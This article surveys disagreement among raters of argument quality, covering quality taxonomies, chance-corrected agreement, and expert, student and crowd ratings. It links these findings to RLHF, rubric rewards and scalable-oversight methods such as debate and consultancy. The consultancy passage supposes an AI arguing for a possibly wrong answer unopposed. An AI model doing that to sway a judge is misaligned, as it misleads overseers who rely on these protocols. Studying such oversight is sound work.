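# What disagreement about argument quality implies for rewarding explanations and debate

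## Argument mining, raters and reward signals

Argument mining is the branch of language technology that finds arguments in ordinary text, separates them into parts and often grades them. In their survey *Argument Mining*, Lawrence and Reed (2019) distinguish it from opinion mining, which can show what people think about a product or policy but not why. Researchers have worked on using it for legal decision support, for software that comments on students' essays, and for systems such as IBM's Project Debater, which argued live against a champion human debater.

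Argument-mining programs learn from examples labelled by raters, whom papers in the field usually call annotators. Raters often disagree about which arguments are good. This disagreement now matters beyond argument mining because developers train language models on the same sort of judgement. A rater, human or AI, scores an explanation, a criticism or a debate speech, and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. If trained raters disagree about which arguments are good, what does a model learn when it is rewarded for good arguments?

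### Claims and premises

Stab and Gurevych (2017), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, treat an argument as a claim plus at least one premise. The claim is a controversial statement, and the premises are reasons for or against it. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, illustrate the split with a short comment on capital punishment. Slightly reworded, it runs:

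- Claim: states should abolish the death penalty.
- Premise 1: it legitimises an irreversible act of violence.
- Premise 2: as long as courts can make mistakes, some risk of executing an innocent person remains.

The original also opens with a phrase that introduces an opinion. An analyst leaves this phrase out because it gives no reasons.

Even in an argument this short, deciding how the parts are linked takes some judgement. Lawrence and Reed distinguish convergent premises, which each support the claim alone, from linked premises, which support it only together. Premise 1 could stand alone as an objection to state violence. But the word "irreversible" also gives Premise 2 much of its force, since a court can release a wrongly imprisoned person but can do nothing for an executed one. Stab and Gurevych left the distinction out of their scheme, and argumentation theorists still dispute whether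 it is needed.

The writer also assumes, without saying so, that a state should not accept any risk of killing an innocent person. Arguers often omit such assumptions because they seem obvious, and sometimes, as Lawrence and Reed point out, to conceal a weakness. A critic can attack this assumption by replying that a risk of error calls only for stricter standards of proof. That reply is an undercutting attack, because it accepts both premises but denies that the claim follows from them. A rebutting attack would argue directly that states should keep the death penalty.

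*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) describes three argument-mining tasks, in increasing order of difficulty: finding argumentative passages, sorting them into claims and premises, and deciding whether one statement supports, attacks or is unrelated to another. General-purpose language models already do the last task fairly well without special training. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that has since had several successors, matched the existing label for 78.0% of items in a collection with three options (for, against, no argument) and for 91.9% in a collection with only the first two. Like the other models tested, it had trouble with some kinds of text, including criticism that a writer implies without stating. The figures measure agreement with the labels, so they are only as reliable as those labels.

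### How raters produce the labels

A labelling project usually starts with written guidelines, and Stab and Gurevych's ran to 31 pages. Raters first read the whole essay to identify its topic and the author's stance, then marked the claims and premises, then linked each premise to whatever it supported or attacked. Three raters worked independently on 80 essays, and the most experienced of them labelled another 322 alone.

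When several raters judge the same text, their answers must be combined. Studies usually take a majority vote for categories such as claim and premise, and a mean for scores. Stab and Gurevych had used a vote in an earlier study but dropped it because the labels in an essay depend on one another. If one sentence is the claim, its neighbours become premises, so a sentence-by-sentence vote could yield a structure that no rater had proposed. They discussed the disagreements in meetings instead. Voting is still used, and in *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), three language models vote on whether a sentence contains a claim. Their vote matches the human majority about as closely as the least consistent human rater matches the other two.

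Grading brings a further complication, because people use scales differently. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2020), in *A Large-Scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, collected 30,497 short arguments on 71 topics and avoided a scale altogether. Ten raters per argument answered one yes/no question: would they recommend that a friend use this argument, unchanged, in a speech, whatever they themselves thought of the topic? One of the two scores that Gretz and colleagues derived is a weighted share of the yes answers,

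$$\text{score}(a)=\frac{\sum_{i\in P_a} w_i}{\sum_{j\in P_a\cup N_a} w_j}$$

where $P_a$ is the set of raters who said yes to argument $a$, $N_a$ is the set who said no, and $w_i$ is the reliability of rater $i$. A complaint that the interest on payday loans traps people in debt scored 1. A contribution that merely agreed with a ban scored 0.09.

The project weights raters by reliability, measured as each rater's average agreement with other raters, corrected for chance. This is meant to give careless raters low weights, but it also gives low weights to careful raters with unusual standards, because the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

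Most published datasets of argument quality no longer show who disagreed with whom. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 103 of them in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* and found individual ratings in only 24. Researchers who explained how they picked their raters most often said they used students or whoever was available (22 datasets). For five datasets, they tried to balance raters by some social or other characteristic.

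Suppose two trained raters, A and B, grade the death-penalty argument on the scale that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues use, where 3 is high, 2 medium and 1 low. Rater A gives it 3 because both premises are believable and relevant to the claim, and any reader can supply the missing step. Rater B gives it 1 because the missing step is the point in dispute, since a risk of error might only call for stricter proof, and because the writer ignores the usual defences of the penalty. Neither has misread the text. Their mean is 2, a score neither would defend, and a majority vote would require a third rater, whose standards would then decide the result.

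### How a rating becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving each of its outputs a number, called the reward signal, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is based on human raters' judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show raters competing answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts a score for any answer. Finally, the first model generates new answers, most of which the raters never see. The reward model scores these answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the first model towards high scores.

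The usual bridge from choices to scores, in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), as elsewhere, is the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ have the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

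Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same procedure but replaces the human rater with an AI model. Cost is a large part of its appeal. Lambert estimates that getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and many new projects do without such data. The mix of human and AI ratings used to train the latest models is not public.

Some tasks need no rater because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run code against tests, and developers can use the result directly as the reward. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that the success of this method also exposed a gap, since no program can determine correctness in open-ended tasks. An essay on the death penalty, for example, has no answer key, so its reward depends on a rater. So does the reward for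 the explanation that accompanies a correct sum, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which a check of the answer alone will miss.

Developers now often fill the gap with rubrics, lists of written criteria that an AI rater ticks off one at a time. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the arithmetic. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The rater records $g_k=1$ if the criterion holds and $g_k=0$ if it does not. The reward is then

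$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A hypothetical rubric for the death-penalty argument has four criteria, which are that it states a clear claim (weight 2), gives a relevant premise (3), answers an opposing view (3) and contains a falsehood (−2, so the absence of one adds 2). A rater who finds a claim, a relevant premise, no answer to opponents and no falsehood produces a reward of (2 + 3 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Another rater also ticks the third criterion, reading Premise 2 as an answer to people who trust the courts, which raises the reward to 1.0.

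A rubric therefore reduces the room for disagreement but does not eliminate it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) held the rubric fixed and varied the AI rater, and the choice of rater made a meaningful difference to the trained model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) concludes overall that training withstands erroneous rewards, but it also names a strong dependence on the rater's quality as a drawback of rubric rewards.

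### Debate, consultancy and critique

A model's output is harder to rate when it draws on knowledge the rater lacks. A person reading a program, for example, may not be able to tell whether it will run. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of how to reward the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it. In one family of proposals, AI systems help the judge, a rater whose task is to give a verdict.

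In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides which is right. The judge may know much less than the debaters and relies on each to expose the other's errors.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong and nobody argues against it. If an opponent helps the judge, the judge should reach more accurate verdicts in debate than in consultancy.

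A critique is an objection that a model writes to help a judge find flaws in an output. A critic can point to a bug in a program or an unsupported step in an explanation without proposing a different answer.

In each method, someone has to decide whether an argument holds up. If developers also use that decision as a reward, any mistakes in it affect what the debaters, consultants and critics learn.

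### Estimating a fact or setting the target

The meaning of a disagreement between raters depends on the question they were answering. Some questions, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a program runs, have a ground truth that doesn't depend on what any rater thinks. AISI builds its agenda on this case and explicitly assumes that a model's outputs have a quality that someone could in principle know. When two raters give conflicting answers to such a question, at least one of them is wrong. It then makes sense to look for the better-informed rater or to average over many, though averaging does not remove errors that the raters share.

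At other times the rating itself is the target, as when raters judge whether an explanation is good or an argument is fit for a speech. Romberg and colleagues hold that an argument may have several valid assessments and no unequivocal ground truth. On that view, Raters A and B can both be right about the death-penalty argument, and their mean of 2 is a mixture of two standards, not a better estimate of a true score. A developer who trains on that mean has decided whose standards count, and how much, perhaps without noticing.

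One text can raise both kinds of question. Gretz and colleagues also asked their raters whether each argument was for or against its topic, and the raters agreed on that far more than on quality. A and B would presumably agree that the death-penalty argument favours abolition. They could even look up wrongful convictions to settle the factual part of their disagreement, which is whether courts make mistakes, but they could not look up how much risk of a mistake is too much.

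Lambert notes that in RLHF preference data, the answer a rater chooses is often only better than the alternative shown, and that every answer on offer may be wrong. The rater may choose an answer because they judge it correct, because they like its clear prose, or partly for both reasons, and a record of only which answer won is the same in each case.

The distinction also applies to debate. When one side's answer is correct, the judge's verdict is an estimate of which answer that is, regardless of how the speeches would rate for quality. In a debate over whether states should abolish the death penalty, the judge can check some facts, but there is no agreed answer against which to check the verdict.

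## What argument quality is and how far raters agree on it

Raters A and B disagreed about the death-penalty argument partly because A graded how believable and relevant the premises were, while B graded whether they were sufficient and whether the writer had answered the other side. Argumentation theorists have names for all four qualities. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) includes them in a taxonomy of 15 dimensions that is now the most widely used in the field.

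### Logic, rhetoric and dialectic

Three of the dimensions are broad, eleven are specific, and the last is overall quality.

*Cogency*, the broad dimension for logic, requires only acceptable premises that are relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for drawing it. Logicians call an argument sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them with certainty, but few everyday arguments meet that stricter standard. For example, no list of facts about courts could strictly prove that states should abolish the death penalty. *Effectiveness* is rhetorical quality, the power to persuade a particular audience. *Reasonableness* is dialectical quality, which is how well an argument helps people who disagree settle the issue in a way they can accept.

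| Broad dimension | Specific dimension | What it requires | The death-penalty argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Local acceptability | Premises worth believing | Yes: nobody can undo an execution, and courts make mistakes |
| | Local relevance | Premises that bear on the conclusion | Yes |
| | Local sufficiency | Premises that together justify the conclusion | Disputed: stricter standards of proof might be enough |
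| Effectiveness | Credibility | An author who comes across as trustworthy | Little to go on: no sources, no sign of expertise |
| | Emotional appeal | Emotions that open the audience to the argument | Some, from the thought of an innocent person's death |
| | Clarity | Plain, unambiguous language that keeps to the issue | Yes |
| | Appropriateness | Language in proportion to the issue | Mostly |
| | Arrangement | Issue, arguments and conclusion in the right order | Yes |
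| Reasonableness | Global acceptability | An audience that accepts the use of these arguments and their wording | Probably |
| | Global relevance | A contribution to resolving the issue | Yes |
| | Global sufficiency | Answers to the objections one could expect | No: nothing on deterrence or retribution |

Raters could dispute some of these verdicts. A supporter of the death penalty may find "act of violence" loaded and mark the argument down for appropriateness. Even if A and B agreed on every row, they could still give different overall scores, because the taxonomy has no rule for combining the rows. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, describe overall quality as a subjective weighting of the other 14 dimensions, so A's 3 and B's 1 could come from different weights alone.

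Weighting doesn't seem to be the main problem. When three experts scored 304 arguments on all 15 dimensions, they agreed more on overall quality than on any of its components. Wachsmuth and colleagues suggest this may mean the taxonomy guides raters well. Alternatively, raters may form an overall impression first and let it influence their other scores. That could explain why the experts' scores for cogency and effectiveness correlate at 0.81 (1 would be perfect), even though an argument can be persuasive without being logical.

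### Correcting agreement for chance

Two raters who both call most arguments strong will often agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, the share of cases in which two ratings of the same argument differ. $D_e$ is the expected disagreement, the share that would differ if we randomly reassigned all the ratings among the arguments. An alpha of 1 means full agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

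Suppose that two raters label ten arguments as strong or weak, and each calls eight of them strong. They agree on eight arguments (seven strong, one weak) and split on the other two. Raw agreement is 80%, so $D_o = 0.2$. The 20 ratings together contain 16 "strong" and 4 "weak", and the chance of drawing two different ones is

$$D_e=\frac{2\times16\times4}{20\times19}\approx0.337$$

which gives

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{0.2}{0.337}\approx0.41$$

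If each rater had called only five arguments strong and they had still agreed on eight of the ten, $D_e$ would be 0.526 and alpha 0.62. The raters would disagree just as often as before, but less agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which many argument-mining studies report for pairs of raters, also corrects for chance agreement and gives 0.375 for the original case. For ordered scales, alpha can also count ratings of 1 and 3 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2.

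Correcting for chance agreement can reverse how two dimensions compare. In the study of 304 arguments, all three experts gave the same score for global sufficiency 44.7% of the time, more often than for any other dimension. But hardly any argument answered objections, so the usual score was 1 and experts were likely to match by chance. Alpha for the two experts who agreed most was therefore only 0.27. For local relevance, all three agreed on only 32.6% of arguments, but the corresponding alpha was 0.47.

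Researchers usually call agreement scores from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. *Do machines dream of artificial agreement?* (Lindahl, 2022) reports this convention, along with doubts about how well such measures suit linguistic data.

### How far the experts agreed

The 304 arguments come from the Dagstuhl corpus, which Wachsmuth and colleagues drew from online debate portals. Later papers give conflicting figures for how far the experts agreed. Wachsmuth and Werner report an alpha of 0.26 to 0.51, depending on the dimension, with overall quality highest at 0.51. Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020) give the same range in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, but Romberg and colleagues give 0.443 for overall quality.

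The figures conflict because they cover different numbers of experts. The original paper's range of 0.26 to 0.51 covers only the two of its three experts who agreed most on each dimension, a detail that the later papers leave out. Romberg and colleagues included all three. Of the four dimensions they recalculated, effectiveness changes most, from 0.45 for the closest pair to 0.314 for all three experts. The lower figures are the right measure of agreement among the experts as a group.

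Even these lower figures came after considerable preparation. In a pilot, seven of the paper's authors scored 20 comments using simple guidelines, and their alpha was at most 0.22 on any dimension. They discussed the results and rewrote the guidelines, and three of them then scored the corpus. The original paper gives availability as the reason for choosing these three, but Mirzakhmedova and colleagues write that they were chosen for their agreement in the pilot, which would have inflated the figures.

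Wachsmuth and colleagues defend the corpus by noting that at least two of the three experts agreed in 87.5% to 98% of cases, depending on the dimension. Three people choosing at random from three scores would produce a majority 78% of the time, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. Where all three experts differed, the corpus records a 2. For example, one argument for banning plastic water bottles received a 3, a 1 and a 2 for effectiveness, so its official score is one that only one expert gave.

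The three experts also differed in how close their scores were to the majority score. Wachsmuth and Werner trained a simple program on features of the text such as length, spelling and pronouns. On five of the 15 dimensions, its scores were closer to the majority score than one expert's were, even though that expert's ratings had helped determine the majority score.

### Experts, students and crowd workers

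Romberg and colleagues wanted to know whether other kinds of raters would give the same scores. Few of the 103 datasets in their review allow this comparison, and for 45 they found no information about the raters. Eighty-nine of the datasets are in English. Datasets measure persuasive effect especially often, partly because some debate sites already let users rate how persuasive a post is. Of the 24 datasets with individual ratings, they considered 14 relevant to perspectivism, the view that some disagreement between raters is valid and belongs in the data.

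The reviewers also disagreed among themselves. Three of them independently sorted the datasets from ten papers into 23 categories of argument quality, and their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.52.

In two collections, different groups had rated the same arguments. Students and crowd workers (people recruited and paid through an online platform) had rescored the 304 Dagstuhl arguments. In GAQCorpus, a larger collection that *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) describes, three experts and a group of crowd workers had both rated 538 arguments. Romberg and colleagues calculated alpha within each group and for the groups combined:

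| Raters | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dagstuhl** | | | | |
| Experts | .372 | .314 | .437 | .443 |
| Students | .230 | .208 | .197 | .233 |
| Crowd workers | .099 | .107 | .111 | .140 |
| Experts and students | .114 | .098 | .134 | .126 |
| Experts and crowd workers | .129 | .121 | .143 | .180 |
| Students and crowd workers | .060 | .072 | .071 | .083 |
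| All three groups | .083 | .085 | .098 | .115 |
| **GAQCorpus** | | | | |
| Experts | .175 | .272 | .258 | .254 |
| Crowd workers | .156 | .148 | .154 | .173 |
| Experts and crowd workers | .142 | .142 | .150 | .165 |

In almost every comparison, experts agree with one another more than other groups of raters do. They may understand the dimensions better, or the Dagstuhl experts may have come to share a standard by writing the guidelines together. Among the GAQCorpus experts, agreement on overall quality was only 0.254, slightly higher than among the Dagstuhl students.

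On overall quality, agreement is 0.443 among the Dagstuhl experts and 0.233 among the students, but only 0.126 when the two groups are combined. The groups probably graded by different standards, or at least with different leniency. If they had applied the same standard and the students had only been less careful, the combined figure should have fallen between the other two.

Romberg and colleagues then asked how this would affect a model trained on one group's scores and used for another group. They imagined a perfect model instead of training one. It predicts exactly the mean score that its own group gives each argument, and they compared those predictions with another group's means. All of the error therefore comes from the difference between the groups.

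On the Dagstuhl scale of 1 to 3, the average error for overall quality was 0.686 points between experts and students, 0.480 between students and crowd workers, and 0.430 between experts and crowd workers. The largest Dagstuhl error was 0.714, between experts and students on effectiveness. For GAQCorpus, the error between experts and crowd workers on overall quality was 0.659.

Wachsmuth and Werner tested a baseline that gives every argument the same score, the average for arguments on other topics. On the same 304 arguments, it missed the experts' mean rating of overall quality by 0.45 points. A perfect model of the students would therefore predict the experts' scores less accurately than this baseline, which uses nothing from the arguments themselves, and a perfect model of the crowd would barely beat it. Part of the error may be a constant difference in leniency, which a developer could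 subtract. That probably wouldn't be enough to fix the student model, though, because when Romberg and colleagues plotted the groups' scores against each other, they saw a common trend only between experts and crowd workers, and the other pairings looked effectively random.

They also ran the test for a model that predicts the whole spread of a group's ratings, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far ratings would have to move to turn one spread into another. Experts and crowd workers were furthest apart on this measure, at 0.179 for overall quality, compared with 0.158 for experts and students. These distances are hard to interpret because they must be in some unit other than scale points. In scale points, a Wasserstein distance cannot be smaller than the gap between the two means, but all the published distances are smaller than the corresponding errors.

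Individual crowd ratings have an alpha of only 0.140, but their averages do better. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, who collected these ratings for *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, compared the mean of ten crowd ratings with the experts' mean and found an alpha of 0.43 for overall quality. They concluded that the crowd handles the task almost as well as the experts, which seems generous because they compared averages of ten people with agreement between individual experts. When they split the crowd ratings into two sets of five, the alpha with the experts on cogency was 0.38 for one set's mean and 0.05 for the other's. On global sufficiency, even the mean of all ten agreed with the experts less than chance would predict (an alpha of −0.17).

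### Finding arguments and linking them

Raters agree much more when they only have to say whether a passage contains an argument. In *Increasing Argument Annotation Reproducibility by Using Inter-annotator Agreement to Improve Guidelines*, Teruel, Cardellino and colleagues had pairs of raters label judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Cohen's kappa was between 0.77 and 0.84 for whether a sentence contained part of an argument, but only between 0.48 and 0.56 for whether that part was a main claim, an ordinary claim or a premise. Merging the two kinds of claim raised the latter range to between 0.51 and 0.64. Some confusion remained because a court's claim becomes a principle of law once issued, and later judgments can use it as a premise.

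Raters found it even harder to agree on the links between parts. For parts that both raters had identified, they agreed that a link existed in only 10% to 19% of cases. When they agreed on a link, they also agreed on its type, such as support or attack, in 85% to 100% of cases. These are raw percentages from a few documents, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but a larger study found the same pattern. In *Benchmark Evaluation for Tasks with Highly Subjective Crowdsourced Annotations* (2022), raters read pairs of sentences from US election debates and chose between support, attack and neither. Among seven experienced raters, only about 5% of disagreements were between support and attack. In the rest, one rater saw a connection and another saw none.

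The same study compared the majority labels of the experienced team with those of a larger open crowd. The two matched for 84% of pairs, but alpha was only 0.24 because most pairs were labelled "neither". Alpha within the open crowd was also 0.24. It rose to 0.43 when the calculation included 103 test questions that many people had answered, even though the share of pairs with full agreement stayed just under 60%. Alpha may therefore be a poor guide when many people each rate a small part of the data.

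Low raw agreement can also be well above chance. In *Ranking the annotators*, Peldszus and Stede (2013) asked raters to work out the whole structure of an argument by choosing one of 71 possible labels for each segment. The raters agreed 44% of the time, but chance would have produced 8%, so kappa was 0.384. The two raters who agreed on eight arguments out of ten had about the same kappa.

### Scores or comparisons

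Some disagreement comes from the rating scale. A strict rater who gives only 1s and 2s and a lenient one who gives only 2s and 3s may still rank the arguments in the same order. Gienapp and colleagues therefore prefer to show raters two arguments and ask which is better, as developers do when they collect preferences for RLHF. Raters then don't need to agree on what "medium" means or have much prior knowledge.

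Scoring arguments separately and comparing them in pairs give broadly compatible results. In *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, Wachsmuth and colleagues took 736 pairs in which crowd workers had picked the more convincing argument, and checked whether experts' separate scores favored the same one. The rank correlation for overall quality was 0.64, the highest of any dimension. Without ties, this would mean that the scores matched the crowd workers' choice in 82% of pairs. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) also found the two methods fairly consistent, especially for pairs whose scores were far apart. The paper recommends saving comparisons, which cost more, for arguments with similar scores.

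It is less clear whether raters agree with each other more when they compare arguments. Gienapp and colleagues cite an earlier project with over 16,000 comparisons, in which the best-ranked rater for each pair matched the reference label 93.5% of the time. But picking the best rater inflates that figure, much as picking the closest pair of experts did, and the project reported no alpha.

Asking a simpler question does not by itself make raters agree. When Gretz and colleagues asked raters whether they would recommend an argument to a friend, the average kappa was 0.12. Each rater judged one argument at a time, so the result is not evidence against comparisons. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) cites this figure but wrongly describes the task as a choice between two arguments. Changing the number of points on the scale doesn't seem to matter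 much either. The GAQCorpus team tried three and five, and agreement was no worse after the switch.

The main practical problem with comparisons is their number. A thousand arguments make 499,500 pairs. Gienapp and colleagues reduced the work by comparing only selected pairs and inferring scores with the Bradley–Terry model, extended to allow for ties. If $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the scores of two arguments and $\tau$ is the gap below which raters cannot tell them apart, then

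$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j-\tau)}}$$

and a tie takes up whatever probability is left after both possible wins. With equal scores and $\tau=0.5$, each argument wins 38% of the time and 24% of comparisons are ties. On existing data, 14% of the judgments produced a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the one from the full set, and 7% still gave 0.82. The team then used the method to score 1,271 arguments from 41,859 judgments.

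Asking raters to compare arguments cannot remove a difference in their standards. If a rival argument against the death penalty answered the point about deterrence but rested on shakier facts, A would probably still prefer the original and B the rival, even without a rating scale. Ranking methods also tend to assume that arguments have a single order from worst to best. Gienapp and colleagues note that nobody had shown this for convincingness, and raters can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

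### What a low alpha leaves open

There could be a fact about which arguments are good even if raters' alpha is only 0.1 or 0.2. If ten untrained people judged whether long mathematical proofs were valid, their alpha might be close to 0, but each proof would still be either valid or invalid.

*Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes disagreement (variation in the labels), subjectivity (dependence on a rater's perspective) and reliability (a rater's consistency, whatever their stance). Raters also disagree on tasks that researchers usually treat as objective, such as judging inferences. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) separates disagreement that a better study design would reduce from disagreement that reflects raters' social identities, two kinds that alpha does not distinguish. It adds that many individual items contain both.

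Romberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate error from legitimate differences of opinion. They still think the modest agreement among the Dagstuhl experts, who had devised the taxonomy themselves, clearly indicates a significant degree of subjectivity. The experts' disagreement is unlikely to come from misunderstanding the guidelines. It could more easily come from the difficulty of the judgments, since someone can understand the definition of local sufficiency and still misjudge whether a particular set of premises is sufficient.

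A high alpha also doesn't show that raters are right. Wachsmuth and Werner found that an argument's length predicted its overall score better than any other type of feature they tried. Scoring longer arguments higher may be partly fair, because a good argument needs a certain number of words. But raters who all favour long texts will agree with one another whether or not the longer argument is better, and the same could be true of the AI models that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues tested on this corpus.

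Training a program on the labels doesn't settle the matter either. Lindahl looked at five collections with moderate agreement and found that programs had learned from all of them reasonably well. In one, raters labelling claims and premises in presidential debates had a kappa of only 0.4, but a program trained on the final labels scored 0.67 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Lindahl suggests that the project may have improved the labels after the first round, that the agreement measure may have been misleading, or that learning the task may not require high agreement. The program may also have learned incidental cues instead of what the raters were supposed to be labelling.

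## Why raters disagree: error, ambiguity and point of view

A low alpha shows only that raters gave different scores. The reason is usually an error, an ambiguity or a difference in point of view, and each needs a different remedy.

A *slip* is a rating that the rater would withdraw after a second look. Rater B might have given the death-penalty argument a 1 because B skimmed past the second premise or forgot which end of the scale was high.

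*Ambiguity* arises when the text or the guideline allows two readings and raters read it differently. If the guideline asks for "sufficient" premises, A may take this to mean enough to make the claim reasonable, and B enough to rule out every alternative. Each score is correct under that rater's reading, and the disagreement ends once someone specifies which reading to use.

Raters differ in *point of view* when they still disagree after reading the text and the guideline in the same way and checking their scores, so better instructions won't resolve the disagreement. Perhaps B thinks a state may accept a small risk of killing an innocent person, as it does when it builds roads, while A thinks executions are different.

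People can also reason carefully and still be wrong. They stand by a carefully reasoned mistake when they review it, just as they stand by a point of view, so researchers need some standard besides the raters' own opinions to tell the two apart. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) defines subjectivity as the existence of several valid ground truths, and counts inattention and misread guidelines as errors. A researcher still has to decide whether a particular rating is an error or a valid view.

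### An ironic defence of censorship

Lauscher and colleagues give a good example in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*. A forum post defends a government's right to censor bloggers. The writer explains that their own government doesn't allow free speech, so they have to argue for this side. They then hesitate ("um") over a reason, and add that firing squads would be unnecessary if everyone repeated what "Our Leader" says. Three linguists scored the post from 1 to 5:

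| | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Rater 1 saw no irony and found the post very unpersuasive. Rater 2 thought the irony made it highly effective. Their mean effectiveness score is 3, which fits neither reading.

Lauscher and colleagues regularly discussed such cases with the raters and usually found that several opinions were possible, which they take as a sign of how subjective the task is. But this case looks more like ambiguity, or even a misreading. The writer presumably meant the post either seriously or ironically, and the hesitation and capital letters suggest irony. If the writer confirmed that it was ironic, Rater 1 would probably change the score. The raters might still disagree about whether satire persuades anyone, and only that disagreement would be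 a difference in point of view.

### Counting the slips

How common is each source? Hautli-Janisz, Schad and Reed tried to count them in *Disagreement space in argument analysis* (2022). They took 67 excerpts from *Question Time*, a BBC political debate programme, and had two trained raters independently map the arguments in each. A senior analyst then compared the maps and sorted 1,402 disagreements:

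- 907 (65%) were errors, meaning that a rater had broken a rule in the manual.
- 288 (20%) came from vague language that raters had pinned down in slightly different ways.
- 207 (15%) came from ambiguity, where the text supported two clearly separate analyses. In one excerpt a politician discussing Covid ended with "So creeping up", which one rater took to mean cases and the other deaths.

Because the raters were well trained, the researchers had expected their disagreements to come from more than simple errors. Some of the errors are minor, such as leaving "I think" in a statement when the manual says to remove it. None of the categories covers differences in values, so any that occurred must have been counted under another category.

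Lindahl (2024), in *Disagreement in Argumentation Annotation*, studied two collections of Swedish social media posts and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Raters marked the passages they considered argumentative. Most of the disagreements Lindahl examined were between plausible alternatives, often about where a passage began or ended. On one set of forum threads, one rater marked 10% of the text and two others marked more than half.

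The two studies differ partly because they gave raters different rules. Hautli-Janisz and colleagues had a manual that specified how to split a sentence, so a rater who split it differently could be making an error. Lindahl's raters could mark passages of any length, so disagreement about boundaries did not count as error. The share of disagreement that counts as error therefore depends on how much the guideline prescribes. Guidelines for argument quality usually prescribe little, which makes slips harder to identify but not necessarily rarer.

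Lindahl also found disagreement that the labels did not show. Three raters marked the same passage of a post about whether a three-year-old should be grateful for a parent's sacrifice, but summarised it differently. One wrote that the child had nothing to be grateful for, and another wrote that the child was too young to understand the sacrifice.

### Ratings that depend on the rater

If point of view matters, ratings should vary with who the rater is. Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, accounted for readers' political and religious ideology and found that prior beliefs mattered more for persuasion than the debaters' language did. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) estimated profiles of readers from their responses to debates, and the profiles were associated with political affiliation. But some features of style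 appealed to readers of all kinds.

In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) also looked at personality. They gave 637 crowd workers a short personality test and asked for their views on topics such as abortion and the death penalty. The workers then read a balanced summary, a factual exchange or an emotional exchange, and gave their views again. Across 5,185 responses, people with extreme views moved slightly less than everyone else, by an average of 0.43 points compared with 0.51.

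The researchers then trained a program to predict whether a reader's change would be low, medium or high. They measured it by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Adding personality raised F1 from 0.44 to 0.56 for emotional exchanges, but only from 0.46 to 0.49 for factual ones and from 0.51 to 0.52 for summaries. Even for emotional exchanges, the share of correct predictions rose only from 53% to 56%. The researchers conclude that conscientious, open and agreeable people find emotional arguments more convincing, but better predictions show only that these traits matter, not whether they make such arguments more or less convincing.

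The main study on politics, *Challenge or Empower* (El Baff, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018), recruited 12 liberals and 12 conservatives, sorted by a political quiz, and had three from each side read each of 1,000 *New York Times* editorials. Readers reported whether an editorial had challenged their view, reinforced it or had no effect. Conservatives answered "no effect" in 1,282 of their 3,000 ratings, compared with 708 for liberals. Both sides felt challenged about equally often (347 and 340 times).

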